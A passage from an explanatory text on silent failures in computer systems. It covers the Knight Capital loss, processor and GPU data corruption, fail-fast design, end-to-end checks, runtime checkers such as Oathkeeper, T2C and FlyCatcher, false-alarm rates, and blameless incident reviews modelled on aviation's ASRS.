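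When the market opened, the eighth server began sending child orders continuously. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders were complete, but it didn't pass this to SMARS. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders turned into more than 4 million trades, or roughly 19,000 for each order. Knight ended up with billions of dollars in positions it had never meant to take, and lost over $460 million.

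Senior staff saw the positions growing as soon as the market opened, so this part of the incident wasn't silent. But their screen didn't display the firm's limits, sent no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. No automatic control enforced the $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up. The staff knew something was wrong but couldn't tell what. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked correctly, which activated Power Peg there too.

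Knight's failure was silent during the hour and a half before the market opened. Unlike GitLab's backup warning, Knight's emails did arrive, but the people who could have repaired the system did not act on them. The SEC concluded that Knight could have prevented the loss by monitoring these emails or having someone double-check the installation. It also criticised Knight for having no control that compared the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it.

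Knight had made a similar but smaller mistake the previous October. It ran a disaster drill over a weekend with test data, and on Monday morning one of its trading desks was still using that data to quote prices. The software treated the test data like any other data, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. It then added a check of the test data to its disaster-drill checklist and made some changes to that one system. According to the SEC, it didn't consider whether its other systems might also send erroneous orders.

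### Processors that miscalculate

Processors themselves can also return wrong results without any sign of error, a possibility the cases above leave out. Engineers at Facebook, now Meta, describe this problem, which they call **silent data corruption**, in *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2021). Engineers at Google reported similar defects in their own machines the same year.

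Facebook stored many of its files in compressed form. When someone requested a file, a program first calculated its decompressed size. If the size was greater than zero, the program decompressed the file and wrote it to a database; otherwise there was nothing to write. Some non-empty files never appeared in the database, and the program reported no errors.

The engineers turned on logging for every step on every machine and traced the problem to a single computer. Its own logs contained no errors, and it appeared healthy by every measure. The wrong results were intermittent because the program spread its work over many cores (the separate calculating units of a processor), and only one was faulty. When the engineers ran the work on one core at a time, they found that core 59 failed consistently, but only for certain numbers.

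The size calculation raised 1.1 to some power and dropped the decimals. Processor core 59 correctly returned 142 for 1.1 to the power 52. For 1.1 to the power 53, it returned 0 every time instead of 156. The program then treated the file as empty and skipped it. The program was not at fault, since skipping an empty file is reasonable.

Finding the defective instruction took much longer. The engineers had to translate the program into about 430,000 lines of the processor's own instructions, then cut these down step by step until 60 lines were enough to reproduce the problem. They then found other wrong results, such as 32,809 instead of 26,854 for 1.1 to the power 107. An error like this is in one respect worse than the zero, because it passes the check for empty files and gives the program a believable but wrong file size. Dixit and colleagues warn that such errors could cut files short.

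Processors don't report these errors because few of their parts check their results. Memory usually has an **error-correcting code** (ECC), a few extra bits stored with the data that let the hardware detect a flipped bit and often repair it. This works because data should come out of memory exactly as it went in. An arithmetic circuit produces a new value, so checking it means repeating at least part of the calculation. Manufacturers test chips before selling them, but some defects appear only after weeks or months of use, and some cause errors only with particular numbers.

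Earlier research had mostly treated such errors as rare accidents, for example when radiation flips a bit, and one estimate put them at one in a million. Dixit and colleagues tested hundreds of thousands of machines and found hundreds of defective processors. They don't give an exact rate, but those numbers suggest something like one machine in a thousand. At that rate, a job that runs on 20 machines has a 2 per cent chance of including a bad one, and a job that runs on 1,000 machines has a chance of

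1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63 per cent.

A defective machine may never process a number that it gets wrong, so the chance of a wrong result is lower than the chance of having a defective machine. Still, a defect that the owner of one computer can reasonably ignore becomes a routine problem for a company with a large data centre.

Errors in graphics processors, which do most of the calculation in AI models, can go undetected in a similar way. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) describes how this happens in Nvidia's H100. Circuits on the chip multiply 8-bit whole numbers and add the products in a 32-bit register. A disturbance in these circuits can flip one bit of the sum. Error-correcting code (ECC) protects the chip's memory, but the sum is already wrong when it reaches memory, so ECC preserves the wrong number without detecting an error.

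The next steps of the calculation hide the error. Suppose the correct sum is 1,000 and the flipped bit is the one worth 1,048,576. The register now contains 1,049,576, which is suspiciously large. But the chip then converts the sum back into an 8-bit number, say by dividing it by 100 and capping the result at 127. The result is 127 instead of 10, and because 127 is an ordinary value, nobody can work back from it to the original error. An exact check therefore has to examine the sum before the conversion.

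Core 59 gave the same wrong answers every time, unlike a transient disturbance, which happens only once. A permanent defect like this can do more damage, but engineers can find it by running the same calculation again.

Hardware errors and careless error handling can also combine. In one of the HDFS failures that Yuan and colleagues studied, a user's computer had defective memory, so almost every block of data it read appeared corrupt. It reported each one to the central server, which marked that copy as bad without checking it. The computer then tried the other copies and reported those too. Once it had reported every copy of a block, the server marked the block as unrecoverable for all users. The system produced many error reports, but they identified the wrong machine as faulty.

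### Stopping at the first error

A program could limit the harm from dropped errors by stopping whenever something goes wrong. Jim Gray, an engineer at the computer maker Tandem, made the classic case for this in 1985. He wanted software modules to be **fail-fast**, meaning that a module either works correctly or detects the problem, reports it and stops. The idea is similar to the fail-stop processor, but applied to software.

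A program that continues after an error may be working with wrong data, which it can pass on to other systems or store permanently. If it stops at once, the damage stays small and engineers can see where the problem started. In a system with spare machines, another can take over in the meantime. Gray also expected a restart to cure many problems, because he thought most faults left in well-tested software depend on rare coincidences of timing.

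Later evidence on that last point is mixed. Yuan and colleagues found that 74 per cent of the failures they studied would happen every time, given the right sequence of events. A restart can still help with such a failure, since the same sequence may not recur soon. But if a particular request causes the crash and the user keeps sending it, the program will keep crashing.

The main objection to failing fast is that a crash can cost more than a wrong answer. If the part of a web page that suggests other products breaks down, hardly anyone wants the whole shop to close. A rough way to compare the two is to let S be the cost of stopping, h the cost per day of carrying on with the error, and T the number of days until somebody notices. Stopping is cheaper when

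S < h × T.

In the postage example, suppose the overloaded catalogue makes the shop undercharge ten customers a day by 20 euros each. By the time the carrier's bill arrives 30 days later, the shop has lost 6,000 euros. If the program had stopped those orders instead, the shop might have lost a few sales, but the monitor would have counted the failed requests on the first day. For the product suggestions, h is close to zero, so it makes sense to carry on and record the error. People who write fallbacks tend to think about S and h but can easily forget T, which can be very large when a failure is silent.

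Yuan and colleagues also provide good evidence for the objection. In 8 per cent of the catastrophic failures they studied, the software shut down an entire cluster because of an error that wasn't fatal. In one HDFS case, the developers had meant each storage machine to fail fast by stopping if it was running the wrong version of the software. But the handler caught every kind of exception, so a brief problem on the central server shut down all the storage machines.

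Much of the disagreement goes away once one specifies how much of the system should stop. Yuan and colleagues reported an HBase handler that could leave a lock in place forever and block every server that needed it. The developers changed the code to clean up and shut down only the server with the problem. In the postage example, rejecting the order for the table would be enough. Stopping the smallest part that might contain wrong data keeps most of the benefit Gray described and avoids most of the disruption. But it isn't always clear where that part ends, especially after a program has sent data elsewhere.

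Failing fast also depends on something detecting the error. Core 59 raised no exception when it returned 0, so even disciplined error handling wouldn't have stopped the program. To catch such an error, engineers have to write a check for a condition that should always hold, such as "a compressed file with contents never has size 0", and leave it running in production.

MongoDB's developers leave many such checks running, and MongoDB has a low share of silent failures. The checks may not be the cause, though, because developers who leave them running may also test more carefully or write clearer specifications.

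The share of failures that are silent can also mislead. Suppose 40 of a system's 100 reported failures are silent, and its developers add checks that cause 100 new, needless crashes. The silent share falls from 40 to 20 per cent, although the system still has 40 silent failures and is now less reliable. Counting the silent failures in one system before and after its developers switched the checks on would give better evidence.

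Cassandra's developers mostly pass exceptions up to code that can deal with them. Only 2 of the 40 Cassandra failures that Yuan and colleagues sampled were catastrophic, the lowest rate of the five systems they studied. But Cassandra also has no central server whose loss could bring down the rest, and that alone might account for much of the difference.

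## Detecting failures that raise no alarm

A check has to compare a result with something that doesn't depend on the component that produced it. Comparing core 59's result with another core's would have exposed the error, but repeating the calculation on core 59 would not have. The "backup complete" email didn't meet this requirement because the backup script generated it.

This principle goes back to the **end-to-end argument**. In *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (1984), Saltzer, Reed and Clark argued that a network can't fully guarantee some things by itself, such as the safe arrival of a file, because only the programs at the two ends have the information needed to do so.

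Suppose computer A sends a file to computer B. A's disk may return wrong data, software on either machine may garble the file while copying it in memory, the network may lose part of it, and either machine may crash halfway. Making every step reliable would be expensive, so Saltzer and colleagues propose a check at the end:

1. A stores the file with a **checksum**, a short number calculated from the file's contents.
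2. A sends the file, and B writes it to its own disk.
3. B reads the file back from that disk and calculates the checksum again.
4. B sends the number to A, which compares it with the original checksum. If they differ, A can send the whole file again.

A network at M.I.T. shows what can happen without this last comparison. Its gateways, the computers that linked several local networks, used checksums to protect data on each stretch between them, so programmers assumed the network was reliable. But one gateway swapped two bytes about once in every million it copied within its own memory, and no checksum covered that step. The fault corrupted some of an operating system's source files, and their owners had to compare them by hand with old listings.

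A checksum that only adds up the bytes would not detect two swapped bytes, since 7 + 3 equals 3 + 7. Checksums used in practice usually depend on the order of the bytes.

Checks along the way still speed up transfers. If a network loses one message in 100, a file of n messages arrives complete with probability 0.99^n. For 100 messages that is 37 per cent, so sending the whole file successfully takes about three attempts on average. For 1,000 messages it would take about 23,000, so the network should resend lost messages itself, though the final comparison is still necessary.

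Saltzer and colleagues apply the same reasoning to acknowledgements. The ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet, confirmed the delivery of every message, but this was of little use to programs because it didn't show whether the receiver had acted on the message. That required an "I did it" from the receiving program. Even that is weaker than the file check, because it is the receiver's own account of its work. An AI agent's message that a refund is on its way has the same weakness.

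### What each method compares

An end-to-end checksum detects almost any change made after it is first calculated, but it can't detect earlier changes. If a faulty processor cuts a file short before then, all later copies will match the damaged file's checksum.

**Reconciliation** compares two records of the same facts, such as the laboratories' case counts and Public Health England's. HBase users once discovered a failure this way by chance, when two commands for reading the same data returned results of different sizes. Lou and colleagues see this as a reason to design systems with overlapping commands. But reconciliation doesn't show which record is wrong, and it misses any error that both records contain. For example, the 500-euro invoice would match the shop's accounts if the accounts took their total from the invoice. Totals can also match by accident, for instance if a transfer loses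 one record and duplicates another, so comparing individual records is safer.

A monitor can also send a **synthetic request**, which imitates a user. The web shop's monitor might order 100 mugs every ten minutes and check that the total is 450 euros, which somebody worked out from the advertised discount. The shop has to keep these orders out of its warehouse and accounts; Knight lost $7.5 million when test data got into real trading. The main weakness is that each request tests only one case, so it can miss the discount fault, as the shop's tests did.

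The right way to detect that the backup script never started is to have it report to a monitor after each run. The monitor alerts the administrator if it has received nothing by, say, 3 a.m. It needs its own copy of the schedule and should run on a different machine, because otherwise the move to a new server could have removed both the job and the check. This method works for any event that should happen regularly. For example, HDFS is supposed to close its log of changes periodically and start a new one, and in one silent failure it didn't. However, the method doesn't detect a message that arrives on time with false contents.

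In a **staged release**, engineers install a new version on a few servers and compare these with a control group still running the old one. Both groups serve customers at the same time, so a change in the season or a sale affects them equally. If the average postage per order falls only on the servers with the new version, that version is probably at fault. The comparison can't reveal faults that both versions share, and it easily misses rare ones. If a fault affects one order in 100,000 and the servers with the new version handle 10,000 orders during the trial, the chance that even one order goes wrong is only about 10 per cent. A staged release would probably have missed the postage fault too, because it had no effect until the catalogue became overloaded some weeks later.

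In a **trial restore**, someone loads a backup onto a spare machine and checks that it is usable. The administrator could compare the number of customers with the number in the live database and check the date of the newest order. GitLab's team would have found the empty backup store at the first attempt. But a restore can succeed even if the data was already wrong when it was backed up, and a successful restore in March doesn't show whether the backups made in April work.

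An **invariant** is a condition that always holds in a correct system and that a program can check while the system runs. In ZooKeeper, every ephemeral node must belong to an existing session. In the shop, an order with furniture in it must weigh more than 0 kilograms. An invariant helps only if its author doesn't repeat the programmer's mistake. A check that copied "more than 100" from the shop's code would pass every wrong invoice.

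Many programs already contain checks that are too simple for this purpose. In 51 per cent of the failures that Lou and colleagues studied, the faulty function had a sanity check, but they estimate that proper checks of this type could have detected only 9 per cent of the failures. Most of these checks run once, when an operation starts, and test whether its inputs make sense. To recognise a leftover ephemeral node, a check must also look up which session created it and whether that session has ended.

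A promise that something will happen "eventually" is also hard to check, because there may be no moment at which it is definitely broken. But 86 per cent of the studied failures broke promises that a program can usually judge at a fixed point in time. Maintenance work such as an upgrade triggered 23 per cent of the failures, so Lou and colleagues advise operators to check for violations during and after such work.

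### Learning rules from old failures

HDFS has more than 6,000 public methods, so writing invariants for all of them by hand would take a very long time. Lou and colleagues' checking tool, Oathkeeper, derives rules from failures that developers have already repaired. After a repair, developers usually add a regression test, which checks that the same bug hasn't come back. Oathkeeper uses this test to find out what the bug had broken. A simplified example with invented events shows how:

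1. Oathkeeper runs the test on the repaired version and records the events in order: session ends, node deleted, snapshot saved, session ends, node deleted.
2. It looks for patterns that fit one of 18 templates. One template is "whenever p happens, q happens later". Three candidate rules fit: a node is deleted after every session end, a session ends after every snapshot, and a node is deleted after every snapshot.
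3. It runs the same test on the buggy version, which produces: session ends, node deleted, snapshot saved, session ends. The last deletion is missing. Oathkeeper drops the rule that a session ends after every snapshot, because the buggy version obeys it too.
4. It tries the two remaining rules on the system's other tests. One of these saves a snapshot without deleting any node, so Oathkeeper drops the rule about snapshots and deletions as a coincidence.

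The surviving rule is that a node is deleted after each session ends. Oathkeeper installs this rule in the production system and checks recent events against it every second. The rule doesn't depend on the cause of the old bug, so it can also detect a different bug with the same effect.

Lou and colleagues tested Oathkeeper on seven failures in ZooKeeper, HDFS and Kafka that occurred 9 to 34 months after the ones it had learned from. It detected six of them, in less than a second on average. One was the ZooKeeper bug of June 2012, which it detected with rules from the crashed Kafka consumer case. In the failure it missed, ZooKeeper notified a reconnecting client that a record had been created, when it should have reported a change to the record's data. Oathkeeper had inferred the wrong rules from a poor older test for such notifications. With all rules switched on, the systems handled 1.27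 per cent fewer operations on average.

### Turning tests into checks

Oathkeeper needs a past failure to learn from. *Deriving Semantic Checkers from Tests to Detect Silent Failures* (Lou, Parikesit and colleagues, 2025) describes T2C, which works from ordinary tests. One ZooKeeper test creates an ephemeral node called "/stest", ends the session, waits, and checks that the node is gone. The test passed for years while other ephemeral nodes outlived their sessions in production.

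T2C separates the test's actions from its check, turns the check into a function, and replaces the fixed name "/stest" with a variable. It then runs the test and records which operations came before the check, here the creation of the node and the end of its session. In production, T2C waits until users' requests produce that sequence for some node, then runs the check on that node. It never creates or deletes anything itself. Before installing a check, T2C runs it alongside the system's other tests and discards it if it raises an alarm.

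Not every test can be converted into a checker. Of 210 randomly chosen tests from six systems, 183 contained an explicit check of a result, and about two thirds of those were general enough to convert. T2C produced 672 usable checkers from four systems.

To find out how well these work, Lou and colleagues searched the four systems' bug trackers for words such as "silent" and "corrupt". They inspected 56 of the 6,190 reports they found and identified 24 silent failures, of which they could reproduce 20, at about a week's work each. T2C detected 15 of the 20, with a median delay of 0.19 seconds. Developers had written the tests behind the successful checkers nearly four years before the failures, on average. They also ran three other kinds of check on the same 20 failures:

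| Kind of check | Failures detected | False alarms, as a share of checks | Lost throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| T2C | 15 of 20 | 1.5% | 4.0% |
| Oathkeeper's rules about events | 5 of 20 | 10.2% | 1.8% |
| Rules about stored values, inferred from test runs | 3 of 20 | 12.0% | 60% |
| Existing tests, run repeatedly on the production system | 1 of 20 | 47.4% | 2.4% |

The percentages are averages over the four systems. The method in the last row resembles synthetic requests, and its poor result fits their weakness, since each test still used its original names and values. But the researchers ran only a sample of the available tests, and nobody had written those tests to probe a production system, so well-designed synthetic requests might do better.

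Oathkeeper's rules detected three of the five failures that T2C missed, so the two together would have found 18 of 20. That is a good reason to combine different kinds of check, even when one performs much better.

These samples are very small. If the 20 failures were a random sample of all silent failures, a 95 per cent confidence interval for T2C's detection rate would run from about 51 to 91 per cent. For Oathkeeper's six out of seven, it would run from 42 to almost 100 per cent. The samples also aren't random, because they include only failures that someone had noticed and reported and that the researchers could reproduce. Lou and colleagues picked the seven Oathkeeper cases because these broke promises related to those in the older failures, and expected the tool to do worse on unfamiliar promises. Oathkeeper detected a quarter of the 20 failures, which nobody had matched to its rules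 in this way.

T2C can also infer the wrong rule from a test. Suppose a test adds the number 1 to an empty list and checks that the list's length is 1. According to *FlyCatcher* (Souza, Lou and colleagues, 2026), T2C may infer that the length should equal the number added, and raise a false alarm when someone adds a 5. FlyCatcher uses a language model to write the checker, and the model can often infer a test's purpose from names and comments.

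FlyCatcher's checkers also keep their own record of what the system's state should be. In one example, a faulty ZooKeeper function always reports that a node has no children (records stored beneath it). ZooKeeper's tests miss this fault because the relevant test calls the function only when the node has no children. FlyCatcher's checker adds each new child to its own list and compares that list with the function's result, so it finds the fault after the first addition. The language model that writes the checkers doesn't see the code of the functions being checked, because it might copy their faults into the checker.

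From 400 tests, FlyCatcher produced 300 checkers that raised no alarm when Souza and colleagues ran the systems' full test suites, 2.6 times as many as T2C. These checkers are therefore consistent with the tests, but not necessarily correct. The maximum slowdown they caused ranged from 2.7 to 40.3 per cent, depending on the system, and 40.3 per cent would be too much for many companies.

### Why most alarms can be false

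A check can be very accurate and still produce mostly false alarms. In a hypothetical example, a system performs one million operations a day, and 10 of them fail silently. A check flags 99 per cent of the failed operations and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the correct ones.

- True alarms: 10 × 0.99 ≈ 10
- False alarms: 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

The engineers get about 1,010 alarms a day, and only about 1 per cent of them are real. If each alarm takes ten minutes to investigate, finding the 10 failures takes 168 hours of work a day, so the engineers will soon stop reading the alarms.

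More generally, if a fraction p of operations fails, the check catches a fraction s of the failures, and it wrongly flags a fraction f of the correct operations, then the share of alarms that are real is

ps / (ps + (1 − p)f).

When failures are rare, the share of correct operations that a check wrongly flags (f) matters much more than the share of failures it catches (s). Suppose ten operations in every million fail. Raising s from 99 to 100 per cent would change almost nothing. A cruder check that catches only half the failures but wrongly flags one correct operation in a million would produce about five true alarms and one false one per million operations. Most teams would be better off with the cruder check, unless a single missed failure is extremely expensive.

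A check that wakes an engineer should test for something that can't happen in a correct system, such as a mismatch between two counts that must be equal. Checks for what merely looks unusual are better suited to a daily report, or to choosing which operations to examine further. For example, one rule about stored values in the T2C experiment required that the size of a certain cache never equal a certain time interval. The two had never been equal in the tests, but they are unrelated.

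A second check can remove many false alarms. If it also wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of correct operations, independently of the first, only one of the 1,000 false alarms remains. But two checks that read the same delayed data will often be wrong together. Oathkeeper repeats a failed check after a short wait, which helps only when the violation was temporary.

It also makes sense to check most closely when failures are most likely. If one operation in 1,000 fails during an upgrade, about half of the original check's alarms will be real.

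The calculation assumes that false alarms are scattered at random, which is too pessimistic for some real systems. T2C raised 403 false alarms in roughly 32,000 checks on ZooKeeper during half an hour of random requests and deliberate network disturbances. Almost all of them came from checkers based on two tests, and removing those checkers would have solved most of the problem. Oathkeeper's false alarms came from 4 to 12 per cent of the rules that became active, depending on the system, and its designers suggest banning such rules automatically.

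Checks are also software and can cause damage themselves. In the acknowledgements of his thesis, *Enhancing Cloud System Runtime to Address Complex Failures*, Lou (2023) recalls that a tool he helped build to find memory leaks caused leaks on Azure's production machines and, according to a colleague, detected its own leak.

### Testing the detector

If a check has raised no alarm for a year, the system may be healthy or the check may be broken. Engineers can find out by **fault injection**, causing a fault on purpose to see whether the alarm goes off.

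The small company's administrator could disable the backup job for one night and wait for the alert. An engineer could change one byte of a file during a transfer, or put an order with a wrong total into a copy of the shop's database. The test should continue until a person receives the alert. If GitLab's team had made a backup fail on purpose and waited for the email, they would have discovered that the mail server was rejecting it. The test is worth repeating after every major change, because an upgrade can break a detector.

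Researchers also use injected faults to measure detectors. Souza and colleagues made many small changes to the code of the systems they studied, and FlyCatcher's checkers detected 5.2 times as many of these seeded bugs as T2C's. This method gives a much larger sample than 20 reproduced failures, and the researchers know which faults are present. But small code changes may not resemble the faults that cause silent failures in practice. Lou and colleagues found that 41 per cent of the failures in their 2022 study occurred only when several kinds of condition were present at once, such as a particular request during a server restart.

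Injecting faults can also expose real bugs. While T2C was running on ZooKeeper 3.9.2, then the latest release, the researchers deliberately disrupted the network. T2C detected that some ephemeral nodes never expired on some servers. The cause was a previously unknown bug in how a server reloaded saved data, and the bug report was marked critical.

Passing a fault-injection test provides only limited assurance. Suppose a team injects 20 faults and the detector finds all of them. A detector that misses 14 per cent of such faults would still have a 5 per cent chance of this result (0.86^20 ≈ 0.05), so the team can't rule out that its detector misses about one in seven. Even this estimate covers only the kinds of fault that the team thought to inject.

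## Blamelessness in incident review

Failures that escape every detector come to light only when a person notices something odd and mentions it. But that person may find it easier to say nothing if they caused the problem or fear looking as if they did. A **blameless** incident review is meant to make speaking up safe. Reviewers ask how each action made sense to the people involved at the time, and they don't punish anyone for an honest account. Software companies took the idea largely from aviation, which has half a century of experience with it.

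### From cockpits to web shops

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was descending through cloud towards Dulles airport near Washington. Its crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and misread the approach chart, so they came down too early and hit a mountain in Virginia. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and discovered it only after landing. They reported it through a new company programme, and United warned its own pilots. According to NASA's *ASRS*, there was no way to pass the warning to other airlines.

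The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a national reporting programme a few months later, but hardly anyone in the industry supported it. Eisenbraun (1980), in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, traces this to distrust. The FAA punishes pilots who break its rules, so reporting a mistake to it was like confessing to the police. Pilots' groups also believed that the FAA had manipulated or left out data from an earlier joint study of near collisions. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which does aviation research and has no power to punish pilots, to collect the reports instead. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976 and originally worked like this:

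1. A pilot or controller who sees or causes something unsafe writes to NASA within five days. The form has a detachable strip with the writer's name on it.
2. NASA checks whether the report concerns a crime or an accident. If so, it goes to the authorities with the name attached.
3. An analyst reads every other report and, if details are missing, tries to phone the writer. About 16 per cent of reports needed such a call.
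4. The analyst sends the strip back to the writer as proof of having reported, and removes anything else that could identify them. NASA tries to do this within 72 hours.
5. The text goes into a database, which NASA searches for patterns. It destroys the original after 45 days.

In return, the FAA gave up disciplinary action against everyone involved in a reported incident, except in cases of accidents, crimes, recklessness, gross negligence or wilful misconduct.

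One early report came from a pilot flying to Las Vegas on a moonless night. A controller told him he could descend to 3,500 feet and gave him a heading. The pilot grew uneasy about the mountains and asked at least three times for the minimum safe altitude before he learned it was 4,800 feet. He landed safely, so there was no accident to investigate. But NASA already had a similar report from another pilot and told the FAA, which changed the procedure.

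The designers of NASA's system for reporting aviation safety problems expected 2,000 reports a year and got more than 5,000. The total is now over 2 million, according to NASA's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*.

James Reason, a British psychologist, supplied much of the theory. In *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997), he argued that a safe organisation needs a **just culture**, in which people trust that they can report their mistakes but also know which conduct is unacceptable. Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, contrasted two views of human error. On the old view, mistakes cause failures, and getting rid of careless people prevents those failures. On the **new view**, a mistake is a symptom of trouble elsewhere in the system, and an investigator has to explain why it seemed reasonable to the person at the time.

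John Allspaw brought these ideas to software. In May 2012, he published *Blameless PostMortems and a Just Culture* on the engineering blog of Etsy, the online marketplace where he worked. He borrows from safety research the distinction between the first and second stories of an incident. The Friday Deploy's *Is your "blameless" culture really blameless?* gives an example in which Bob uses a tool to take a server out of service for maintenance, and the whole site goes down. The first story is that Bob made a mistake. The second is that the tool removes every server if its user doesn't name one, so sooner or later somebody else would have done the same. A company that looks for the second story makes the tool ask for confirmation, whereas one that stops at the first tells Bob to be careful.

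Google's 2016 book on site reliability engineering, the work of keeping large services running, cites Allspaw's essay and helped spread the idea. It tells reviewers to assume that everyone had good intentions and did the right thing with the information they had. This can't be literally true of every incident, so it makes more sense as a starting point for an inquiry, because a reviewer who assumes it will look for information that people lacked.

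### Blameless, anonymous and unaccountable

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) protects people by removing their names. Blameless reviews in software usually keep names, and in a team of five, removing them wouldn't hide anyone's identity because everyone knows who was on call. *Why Etsy engineers send company-wide emails confessing mistakes they made* reports that Etsy employees who had made a mistake would even email colleagues to explain how it happened, so that nobody repeated it. Google once gave an engineer two bonuses and applause at a company meeting for quickly reversing a release of his that had taken down a critical service for four minutes.

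A blameless review can still hold engineers accountable, depending on what accountability means. If it means being punished for a mistake, a blameless review does remove it. For Allspaw, it means that engineers give a full account of what they did and then help prevent a repeat. He thinks they should have a large part in prevention because they know their own mistakes best. Code for America's *From Accident to Investment* calls this forward-looking accountability.

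Besides blameless reviews, a just culture needs rules for inexcusable conduct, such as sabotage, and a way to deal with that conduct outside the review.

### The argument

The case for blameless reviews is a practical one and doesn't depend on anyone being kind:

1. The people closest to an incident know things that no log records.
2. If they fear punishment, they keep some of these things to themselves.
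3. Without that knowledge, the conditions for the next incident stay in place.
4. So an organisation that wants fewer incidents should not punish people for honest accounts.

Allspaw describes what happens otherwise as a cycle. Suppose the small company whose backups stopped reprimands the man who forgot to carry over the schedule. He and his colleagues conclude that it is safer not to volunteer anything. Later he moves another nightly job, and after a week he notices that a sales report looks short. Sales may just have been slow. If he mentions it, he will either remind everyone of the backups for no reason or be blamed again, so he says nothing. His manager hears of no problems and thinks the reprimand worked. The job keeps losing records, and by the time somebody finds out, the loss is large and the next reprimand is worse.

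Fear of blame does the most damage when a failure is silent. If the database crashes, an alert goes off whether or not anyone is afraid. People may hide the cause, but they can't hide the outage. If a job quietly loses records, an engineer's suspicion may be the only signal, and an engineer who fears blame may not report it.

Suppose a silent failure produces an odd sign once a week, and whoever sees it reports it with probability q. The company then waits 1/q weeks on average to hear of the failure. If fear of blame lowers q from 1/2 to 1/4, the average wait rises from two weeks to four.

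Punishment may also make people more careful. Say it reduces the number of failures by a fraction d, while people report only a fraction r of what they used to. If the damage grows steadily until somebody speaks up, the total changes by a factor of

(1 − d) / r.

Punishing people therefore reduces the damage only if d is greater than 1 − r. If reporting halves, punishment has to prevent half of all failures just to keep the damage from rising. When a failure sets off an alarm, the time to detect it hardly depends on r, so even a weak deterrent could reduce the damage in the short run. A manager who has mostly dealt with crashes may well have seen punishment work.

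### Do people know what logs don't?

A log can record that an engineer at GitLab ran a delete command on the main database server, but not what the engineer expected the command to do. Allspaw wants reviews to collect what people expected and assumed, and what they thought was happening at each moment.

ASRS provides some evidence that such knowledge is useful. About 70 per cent of its early reports contained information about human error, and one NASA official said that writers often described mistakes they wouldn't tell anyone else about. But Langhorne Bond, the head of the FAA, told Congress in 1979 that his agency already knew about most of the problems ASRS found. His regional directors had unanimously told him that it gave them no significant new data. He also pointed out that the FAA could verify its own information but couldn't identify the people who wrote ASRS reports.

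Bond had an interest in saying so, because he wanted to end the immunity. ASRS had also just contradicted the FAA's projections about near collisions. Still, verification is a fair concern for any review that relies on memory. People forget, and once they know how an incident ended, they may remember being more or less certain than they were. Reviewers therefore need the log to establish the times and commands, and the person involved to explain them.

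### Does fear keep people quiet?

Aviation authorities in three countries changed the risk people faced when they reported, or saw it change, and the number of reports rose or fell each time. The American figures in the table come from Eisenbraun. The Danish ones come from Christensen (2007), in *Learning from Incidents*, and ICAO's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), a paper Denmark presented to the UN's aviation agency. The Dutch figure comes from Moxon, in the magazine Flight International.

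| What changed | Reports afterwards | Another possible influence |
|---|---|---|
| United States: the FAA ended immunity in a scheme for near collisions that ran from 1968 to 1971 | Fell so far that the FAA abandoned the scheme | Pilots distrusted the FAA's use of the data |
| United States, 1976: NASA took over the collection of reports | Rose about tenfold | Pilots' and controllers' organisations now backed the scheme |
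| Denmark, 1997: the regulator had to disclose reports under the freedom of information act | Half as many in 1998 as in 1996 | Airlines reproached the regulator |
| Denmark, 2001: a law banned both punishment and disclosure | Reports on flight operations rose by more than 75% | The law also made reporting compulsory |
| Netherlands, 2000: prosecutors charged three air traffic controllers | Controllers' reports fell by 50% | None known |

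The Dutch case began in 1998 at Schiphol airport in Amsterdam. A Delta Air Lines jet was taking off in poor visibility when its pilots saw a Boeing 747 being towed across the runway, and they managed to stop. The court found the three controllers partly to blame but did not punish them, and reports still fell. In Denmark, reports fell after disclosure, without any new penalty. The prospect of a trial or a headline therefore seems to be enough to discourage reporting, and a company that never fires anyone could still frighten its staff into silence by embarrassing them.

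None of these comparisons had a control group, and some of the figures come from authorities that wanted legal protection for people who report. Compulsory reporting under the 2001 law could explain the whole Danish rise, though not the earlier fall. Fear is still the most plausible common cause, because reports fell when people were more exposed and rose when they were less exposed, in different countries and decades.

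People also stay quiet for reasons other than fear. Houtman (2009), in *What is the Relationship between the increased use of the Penal Code*, a master's thesis supervised by Dekker, draws on 57 interviews and 35 questionnaires, mostly with people in Dutch aviation and the justice system. He concludes that prosecution makes people report less, and calls this proven, which is too strong for a study based on what people said about their own behaviour. He also found that people seldom gave fear of the courts as their first reason for not reporting. Other reasons were shame and the effort that reporting takes, so a blameless policy won't help much if the report form takes an hour to fill in. Christensen lists fear as one influence among several, including whether people know the system, find it easy to use and see any benefit in it.

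Houtman's most useful finding is that pilots and controllers reported incidents that recorders on board or in the control tower had captured anyway, and kept quiet about others. If software engineers behave like this, a company that punishes mistakes will still receive reports, but they will mostly repeat what is in the logs. Its managers could then easily believe that nobody is hiding anything.

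All this evidence comes from aviation, where a controller may be prosecuted and a pilot may lose a licence. A programmer who admits a mistake usually risks a bad performance review or, at worst, the job. The effect could be weaker in software, and a count of aviation reports can't measure how strong it is there.

### Do the facts prevent the next incident?

The crash of TWA 514 suggests that missing facts can be deadly. It also shows that honesty isn't enough, because the United crew told the truth and their airline acted on it, but the warning never reached the TWA pilots.

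Even when the facts reach the right people, little may change. An advisory committee that praised ASRS in 1979 admitted that the program hadn't yet led to significant changes in how the aviation system was organised. It had produced smaller repairs, such as a new surface for a runway that was slick in the rain and corrections to outdated charts. Knight Capital knew why its test data had reached the market and repaired that one system, but lost far more the following year through another system. A review needs someone with the authority and budget to act on its findings.

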